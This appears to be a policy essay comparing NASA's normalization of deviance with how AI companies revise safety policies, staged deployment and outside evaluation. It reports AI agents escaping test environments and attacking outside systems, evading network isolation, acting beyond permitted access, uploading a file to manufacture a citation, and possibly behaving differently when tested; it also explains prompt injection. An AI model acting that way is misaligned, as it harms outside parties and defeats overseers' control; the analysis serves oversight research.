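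*Production pressure* leads people to treat safety work as an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues see it in the competition among a handful of companies and in the rivalry between the United States and China. They claim that it has already reversed the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution must prove their case. Their support for this claim is thin, since three of the four works they cite for it appeared between 2014 and 2018, before any of these companies had a formal release policy. OpenAI's written framework puts the burden on those who want to release. NASA's rules also put it on those who wanted to launch, but it still shifted during the teleconference before the Challenger launch, so researchers would need accounts of actual release meetings to determine whether it has shifted at AI companies.

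*False assurance from success* means treating a safe record as proof of a safe system. Barkett and colleagues argue that companies treat good scores on standard tests this way, and that each uneventful release makes stricter standards harder to defend. As evidence of the danger, they cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment failed, but showing normalization would require evidence that OpenAI had accepted earlier, milder escapes.

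The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes several earlier, milder incidents that OpenAI revealed in September 2026. In October 2025 a model under test could not find the public data it was supposed to cite, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite that. In April 2026 OpenAI told a group of agents to use only local files, but one put files on the public internet to share them with the others. Like the first eroded O-ring, these were small events that the designers had not intended. Whether OpenAI normalized them depends on how its staff classified them at the time.

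Barkett and colleagues base their case for *structural secrecy*, in which warnings fail to reach the people who decide, largely on safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products had come first. These departures may fit Charles Perrow's emphasis on power better, because researchers who resign over leaders' preference for the product have often already told those leaders about the danger, and the leaders have decided against the warning.

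Barkett and colleagues consider *weakened oversight* perhaps the most advanced mechanism. AI developers define their own tests, run them and enforce the results, much as Boeing's employees did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. A company can also weaken its internal oversight. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

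The paper calls this mechanism "erosion", although AI developers never had a strong regulator to lose. Outside scrutiny grew in some respects during 2026. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff, and both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worried that a company could write one safety document for the law and another for internal use, as he thought Anthropic had done for a California statute. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to show how its practices met legal requirements, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

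Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it. Researchers could also leave, and policies could be revised, at companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They chose the three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

### A known flaw in AI agents

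The security researcher Johann Rehberger, quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, makes a narrower claim that would be easier to check. It concerns AI agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions such as sending e-mail or running code. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the model may follow them. Rehberger writes that models do not follow their instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, yet more and more systems let their output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies relax or skip human checks because "it worked last time".

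This is closer to the O-ring problem than the general pressures that Barkett and colleagues describe, because engineers know about the defect and keep building on top of it. Willison, however, uses "normalization" more loosely, to mean getting away with ignoring safety protocols.

A period without attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than a run of safe flights. Attackers choose when to act, and they have more reason to do so as agents gain access to money and private data, so a year without a successful attack may be a poor guide to the next year.

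Using a flawed component can be reasonable if engineers limit the damage it can do, as they did by inspecting the cracked turbine blades in the Shuttle's engines. An AI agent that can read messages but needs a person's approval to send one is limited in a similar way. Rehberger claims that companies are removing these limits without better evidence of safety. To test this claim, researchers would have to compare the permissions that products gave their agents over time with the known rates of successful attacks.

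### Decisions that suggest drift

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios, Anthropic would now hold back a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The new policy had an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, kept it.

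Anthropic argued in its rewritten policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. It also said its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

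The argument about competitors is serious, but a commitment that lapses when rivals catch up offers the least protection when competition is closest. The timing also gives reason for suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have triggered further requirements, and Anthropic added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". NASA similarly signed the waiver for its booster joint a week before the flight that needed it.

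Anthropic supplemented its judgment about the threshold with a separate published report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The February rewrite also introduced the Risk Reports. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is much weaker than the old pledge because any company is free to pause.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company restarted the run on 28 August. On 20 September, another model in training exploited a configuration flaw to get past its network isolation and gain limited internet access. NASA made a similar mistake in 1985, when it relied on a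 stronger leak test to solve a problem the test did not cover. However, OpenAI had tightened its controls before restarting, and the September escape was far smaller than the July attack.

A dispute over labels also resembles NASA's history. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this claim, according to a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that one test environment, run by another company, was set up wrongly, and that the models were deliberately run without their normal safeguards. But a setup error explains how a model could reach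 an outside system better than it explains why the model attacked it. A label that covers only the first question can lead investigators to stop too early, as "turnaround issue" did with foam at NASA.

### Decisions that suggest caution

After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company said it needed the time for safety and security work and that the halt had put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI cited the halt as an example of a choice it had to make without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Its new monitoring also added about 20 percent to the computing it needed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*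 (2026).

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the closest equivalent to a readiness review that ends in "no-go", because staff found a problem before release and leaders gave up a launch date over it.

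Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents it had reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, so the end of the pause depended partly on results, not only on a date.

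In November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company wanted better alignment and stronger security for the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejected a full stop, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build such systems first.

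The delay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a company might be expected to avoid bad news about its schedule. The share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading can have many causes, but the delay at least did not lead to an immediate fall in the price. According to the same article, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

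These pauses are evidence of caution, but they do not rule out normalization. NASA also stopped for new faults while it kept flying with familiar ones. Most of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed new and alarming events. A harder test is how each company treats a weakness that staff have seen many times and learned to work around, such as prompt injection.

### How models differ from rockets

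NASA had a written design standard that prohibited the damage it later accepted, so an outsider could see the departure. AI developers have no such settled standard. They set their own thresholds and revise them as they learn more, and Barkett and colleagues point out that common practice then becomes the baseline. This makes slow drift harder to recognize. The best available comparison is with a company's own earlier policy, which is one reason the February rewrite drew so much attention.

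Engineers could also measure the damage to an O-ring, though their figures sometimes differed. Anthropic, by contrast, described the assessments behind its Opus 4.6 decision as "more subjective than we would like". One limitation listed in its August Risk Report was that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

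Another limitation in that report has no parallel in the Shuttle program. An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, so a good result may not predict how it will act in use. The pressure tests on the booster joints were sometimes misleading, but the joints could not recognize a test and change their behavior because of it.

AI companies release new models several times a year, each with new capabilities. In its busiest year, 1985, NASA flew nine Shuttle missions on vehicles of largely the same design. However, customers may use a single model millions of times, so common faults appear quickly. A million uses without a serious incident would put the 95 percent upper bound on the incident rate at about three in a million, far lower than NASA could establish from 24 flights. But at a billion uses, a rate of three in a million would mean 3,000 incidents. The calculation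 also assumes that future uses resemble past ones, which is doubtful if users find new purposes or attackers find new methods.

A developer can withdraw a model or narrow what it may do, whereas nobody could stop a Shuttle launch once the boosters had ignited. That difference is a good reason to accept more uncertainty at the start of a staged release, unless the harm would be immediate or somebody has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can run it elsewhere. Anthropic's Risk Report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately for the models the company uses internally.

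People who work on AI safety know about these dangers. Barkett and colleagues list this among the limits of their comparison, since the leading companies employ large safety teams and publish warnings about their own products. NASA had less of this awareness before Challenger. By 2003 it had the Presidential Commission's report and Vaughan's book, but its managers still accepted foam loss, so knowing about the pattern does not reliably prevent it.

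### The learning-or-drift test

Barkett and colleagues propose studying how companies revise their safety policies over time to tell whether they are learning or drifting. If a company is learning, they expect its revisions to follow new safety information and to strengthen or qualify its thresholds. If it is drifting, they expect its revisions to follow competitors' moves, make the language more permissive, and entrench exceptions for competition.

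NASA's history shows that the timing of a revision is not enough to judge it. The agency changed its standard for O-rings after new safety evidence, the erosion on 41-B, and no competitor was involved, so the change would count as learning under the timing part of the test. The direction of the change revealed the problem, because NASA responded to unexpected damage by permitting more of it. A fair test therefore has to record both what preceded a revision and whether the revision made the standard stricter.

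The table applies this to the main public decisions.

| Decision | Effect on the standard | Stated reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Looser: tests every six months instead of three | The company had finished its last tests three days late and wanted to avoid rushed ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Looser: may adjust safeguards if rivals release risky models without them | Competition |
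| Anthropic, May 2025 | Looser: security standard excludes more insiders | The first model to need the standard was eight days from release |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Mixed: pledge to pause dropped, Risk Reports added | Competition and ambiguous thresholds |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Stricter: the Trust can request outside review | None given |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Stricter: training run halted, more monitoring | Safety incident |
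| OpenAI, September 2026 | Stricter: 11-day halt and a shelved model | Safety incident and internal tests |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Stricter: next model delayed by at least six weeks | A higher standard, with no incident |

The looser decisions are mostly changes to written policy, and two of them explicitly concern competitors, as the drift explanation predicts. OpenAI promised in its 2025 clause to keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm, according to AiNews. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revised framework as a whole, though some praised its clearer risk categories. The stricter decisions mostly followed safety failures, as the learning explanation predicts, but several were temporary halts. A company can pause after an incident and still have weaker written commitments than it had two years earlier.

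Eight decisions from two companies are too few to settle the matter, and the result depends on which decisions are chosen. The reasons in the table also come largely from the companies. Competitors launch so often that almost any revision will come within weeks of a launch, so a researcher looking for a competitive event will nearly always find one. A company can also pause after an incident because of the bad publicity, without having learned much.

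Public documents are good evidence of what companies promised and when they changed it. Anthropic publishes its old policies, marks the changes in most of the newer ones and archives its retired goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outside testers in its reward program combined. In October it reported meeting the goal and described the comparison. Anthropic judged its own result, but by a criterion it had stated eight months earlier. Thiokol, by contrast, asked Marshall to close the O-ring reports while still looking for a solution.

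Public documents are much weaker evidence of what staff knew when a company made a decision. OpenAI disclosed the October 2025 upload about 11 months after it happened, so anyone who applied the test in the summer of 2026 would have left that incident out, with no way of knowing it was missing.

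## What the accidents imply for releasing AI in stages

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether AI developers are learning or drifting, but a developer can organize its releases to make drift harder. In staged deployment, a company gives a system more users or wider powers in steps, and decides before each step whether to continue. Each decision resembles a flight readiness review, and NASA's failures suggest six rules for making it.

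| Rule | Failure at NASA |
|---|---|
| Widen access only on positive evidence of safety | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger's motor was *not* ready |
| Write down tolerances before a stage begins, and reopen the approval if a result falls outside the prediction | An O-ring on 51-B eroded past the predicted maximum, and its depth became the new worst case |
| Record accepting, waiving and closing separately, and let waivers expire | Marshall's staff closed the O-ring reports while engineers were still looking for a fix |
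| Send dissent and caveats upward unabridged | An 18-page analysis shrank to a short entry that left out the warning about cold |
| Let someone outside the release schedule stop it | Lawrence Mulloy both set and lifted the launch constraint on his own hardware |
| Never let a benign label cancel the collection of data | Managers who saw foam as a repair matter canceled the request for pictures of Columbia |

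Barkett and colleagues propose versions of several of these rules. Under their "conditionally staged deployment," a company needs affirmative evidence of safety to advance to the next stage, and the people who can halt a release are independent of those who ship it. They argue that a company that advances by default, and halts only on proof of failure, reverses the burden of proof as NASA did.

### How much evidence a clean record provides

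Suppose a developer releases an AI agent that reads a user's files and drafts e-mails. The developer will tolerate one serious unauthorized action, such as deleting files without permission, per 10,000 sessions. Invited users run 1,000 sessions, and no such action occurs. By the formula used earlier for safe flights, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is still about 1 in 330, or 30 times the tolerance. The developer would need about 30,000 sessions without a serious unauthorized action to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000.

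The table gives the chance that agents of different quality would get through each trial without an incident.

| True rate of serious actions | 1,000 sessions | 30,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 95% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 74% |

The short trial would pass an agent with ten times the tolerated incident rate more than a third of the time. The long trial would almost always catch that agent, but it would also reject an agent with half the tolerated rate 78 percent of the time. The developer could allow for one incident by running about 47,400 sessions, but it has to choose this before the trial begins. Planning for 30,000 sessions and extending to 47,400 only after seeing one incident would raise the chance of passing an agent exactly at the tolerated rate from 5 to about 8 percent.

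A session counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a serious action in it. If the developer's monitoring catches half of the serious actions, the developer needs 60,000 sessions. NASA's "no anomalies" entry for shuttle mission 61-C covered joints that nobody had inspected yet.

Suppose the agent passes, and the next stage lets it make payments. Its clean record includes no payments, so the developer can't use it to put an upper limit on the risk from payments. If one session in ten involves a payment, 30,000 new sessions will include about 3,000 payment sessions. If none of those fails, the developer can put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on their failure rate. Holding payment sessions to the original tolerance would take about 300,000 new sessions.

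New users can raise the risk even if the agent stays the same. Suppose ordinary users set off a serious unauthorized action once in 50,000 sessions. A public release then attracts attackers, who make up 1 percent of sessions and succeed once in 50 tries. The overall rate rises to about 1 in 4,500, more than twice the tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The first stage, with only ordinary users, would still have had a 55 percent chance of completing 30,000 sessions without a serious action. At a million sessions a day, even an agent at the tolerance would take about 100 serious unauthorized actions daily, so the developer should also ask whether the tolerance still makes sense.

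A developer can learn about attackers faster by attacking its own agent. If attackers make up 1 percent of sessions and fewer than 1 in 100 of their attempts succeed, they add less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate. If about 300 test attacks all failed, that would support the 1 in 10,000 figure, provided that the test attacks are as good as real ones and the guess about attackers' share of sessions is right.

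Requiring this evidence delays release. At 1,000 sessions a day, a 30,000-session trial takes a month, and Anthropic considers six weeks a substantial delay for a whole model. Meanwhile, customers go without the benefits, and a less careful competitor may release first. These drawbacks justify tolerating more mistakes that the developer can undo, but not more permanent harm.

In practice, developers can't use clean sessions to show that the rarest and worst outcomes are unlikely enough. A developer that would accept a catastrophe at most once in 10 million sessions would need 30 million clean ones, and a failure during the trial would be the catastrophe itself. The developer needs a safety case built on tests and safeguards instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that recommended safety cases as a key input to deployment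 decisions.

Outside evaluators could test these arguments claim by claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or falsify its safety claims. In a pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether training gave a model incentives to subvert its developers, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this work must begin long before public release, because tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack.

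### Tolerances and surprises

Thiokol wrote down a limit for O-ring erosion, but reviewers kept approving flights after a ring exceeded it. A written limit is useful only if exceeding it has a fixed consequence. When a result exceeds a limit, an AI developer should therefore reopen the release approval and should not raise the limit because of that result alone.

The tolerance should also describe the kind of failure the developer expects, since the erosion on 51-C was within Thiokol's limit but was a kind its calculation did not cover. Suppose the developer in the example expects about 20 minor unauthorized actions in 30,000 sessions, all involving an agent opening the wrong file. If it sees 35, the prediction is probably wrong, because the chance of seeing that many if it were right is well under 1 percent. A single case of an agent hiding what it had done should also reopen the approval,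 even if the total is below 20.

A written prediction of the anomalies expected in each stage partly answers the objection that every model shows anomalies. According to Barkett and colleagues, operators before the Three Mile Island accident handled routine anomalies informally because they could not treat each one as a potential crisis. With a written prediction, staff can log the expected anomalies and spend their time on the unexpected ones. But a developer can avoid reopening approvals by predicting a wide range of problems, so someone else should challenge the prediction before the stage begins.

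Policymakers have partly adopted the idea of setting limits in advance. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues also put choosing risk criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyzes the risk.

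Companies have found it harder to define safety measures before their models need them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safety measures, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the next level. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

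A threshold can also be too vague for people to agree on whether it has been crossed. METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. A developer can reduce such disputes by agreeing beforehand on the measurement and on who will interpret it.

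### Approvals with an end date

A release record should show whether a manager has accepted a risk, waived a requirement or closed a problem. For example, if a company accepted the risk of prompt injection in a product that needs a person's approval to send messages, the record would still list prompt injection as an open problem. A waiver should expire unless somebody renews it.

Renewing a waiver can become a formality, as it did when Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint for six flights in a row. There can also be too many waivers to review carefully. If NASA had reviewed its 3,233 waivers once a year, managers would have faced about 13 every working day and would probably have signed many without much thought.

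A developer can limit the number of renewals by tying expiry to changes that affect the risk, such as new tools, new users or a large increase in traffic, with a calendar date as a fallback. It can also require each renewal to cite evidence gathered since the last one. Because an agent is software, the developer can program its permission to switch off on the chosen date, so that it doesn't keep running on a forgotten waiver as the Shuttle did.

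NASA managers set a similar limit on STS-121, when they accepted the old foam ramps for only a few flights. In AI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes close to this. It assessed whole companies, including their internal models, and METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of waiting for public releases. But no company's permission to operate depended on keeping the assessment up to date. Companies can also postpone expiry dates, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six.

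### Caveats on the way up

Senior reviewers cannot read everything, and NASA's managers were already overloaded with information before Challenger, so sending every document upward would probably make things worse.

Mulloy could have put the cold-weather warning on one line of his chart, so length was not the reason headquarters missed it. A better rule would let the people who raise a caveat write a short statement of it that nobody above them may edit. Barkett and colleagues add that companies should answer safety objections in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. The written answer may still reject an objection, since dissenters can be wrong.

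*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". The public wording matched the central estimate but left out this caveat, though the omission does not show that Anthropic's leaders were unaware of it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

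Redaction creates a similar problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster and so increase the danger. That is a serious reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but not from a company's own board or a regulator bound to confidentiality.

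### Who can stop a release

In December 2025 METR counted 12 AI developers with published safety policies. Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. The developers mostly decide for themselves whether the conditions apply.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems, are the main new attempt at outside scrutiny. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. CNA does not mention any power for METR to stop a release.

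OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and on 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

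Outside reviewers can also let their standards slip. Barkett and colleagues describe how decades of trust between Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration replaced independent checks, and how the agency's managers overruled their own engineers. AI evaluators face similar pressures because companies choose them and control their access. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic's position had softened within days. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

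Some safeguards concern how evaluators are paid and chosen. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. In September more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and that companies use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. A second evaluator could notice if the first had become too trusting, unless both rely on the same summary from the company.

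Giving reviewers a permanent veto would be risky, because they would also block safe releases and lose little by doing so. A compromise would let them hold a release for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after which the company's leaders could overrule them only with a signed public explanation. Reviewers would then have more power than the two officials who voted against launching STS-121, whose objections did not delay the flight. Leaders determined to proceed could still wait out the 30 days.

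### Labels and data

The last rule deals with labels such as "turnaround issue" and "misconfiguration", which can end an inquiry too early. Under this rule, a company would keep collecting data on an agent's escape from a test environment even after tracing the escape to a setup error.

No company can collect everything, and customers have a right to privacy. Anthropic keeps customer data off limits even to METR. The rule doesn't require unlimited data. Staff may cancel a collection because of privacy, cost or danger, and they should record which reason applied, but "we already know this is harmless" is not an acceptable reason while that is still in question.

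Investigators also need time to study what they collect. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often missed key details or was wrong. Interviews with staff could fill some of the gaps. But under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may still say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

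### When people follow the rules and still drift

Barkett and colleagues themselves raise a general objection to all six rules. Normalization works through people who follow the rules, so the researchers think additional rules are unlikely to be enough. They also recommend teaching staff to recognize normalization and asking teams, before each release, to write out a plausible chain of decisions that would end in failure.

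NASA's record supports much of this objection. Mulloy treated Marshall's 1980 rule on open problems as only a duty to discuss them, and nobody corrected him. A developer could weaken any of these rules the same way, for instance by treating a reopened approval as just another agenda item.

Some rules are easier to reinterpret than others. "Address the problem at the review" lets the person who wants to proceed decide what it means. A requirement of 30,000 trial sessions with no serious action, or a permission that expires on a set date, leaves much less to interpretation. Someone can still change the number or the date, but the change would be visible to anyone with access to the record, unlike Mulloy's private understanding of a launch constraint.

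A developer can also test whether its reviewers still apply the rules. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has worked with METR to stress-test the systems that monitor its models. A developer could similarly have an outside team give its release reviewers documents containing a realistic but invented anomaly that falls outside the written tolerance, then stop the exercise before any real release. If the reviewers approve the stage, the developer learns that they no longer enforce the tolerance.
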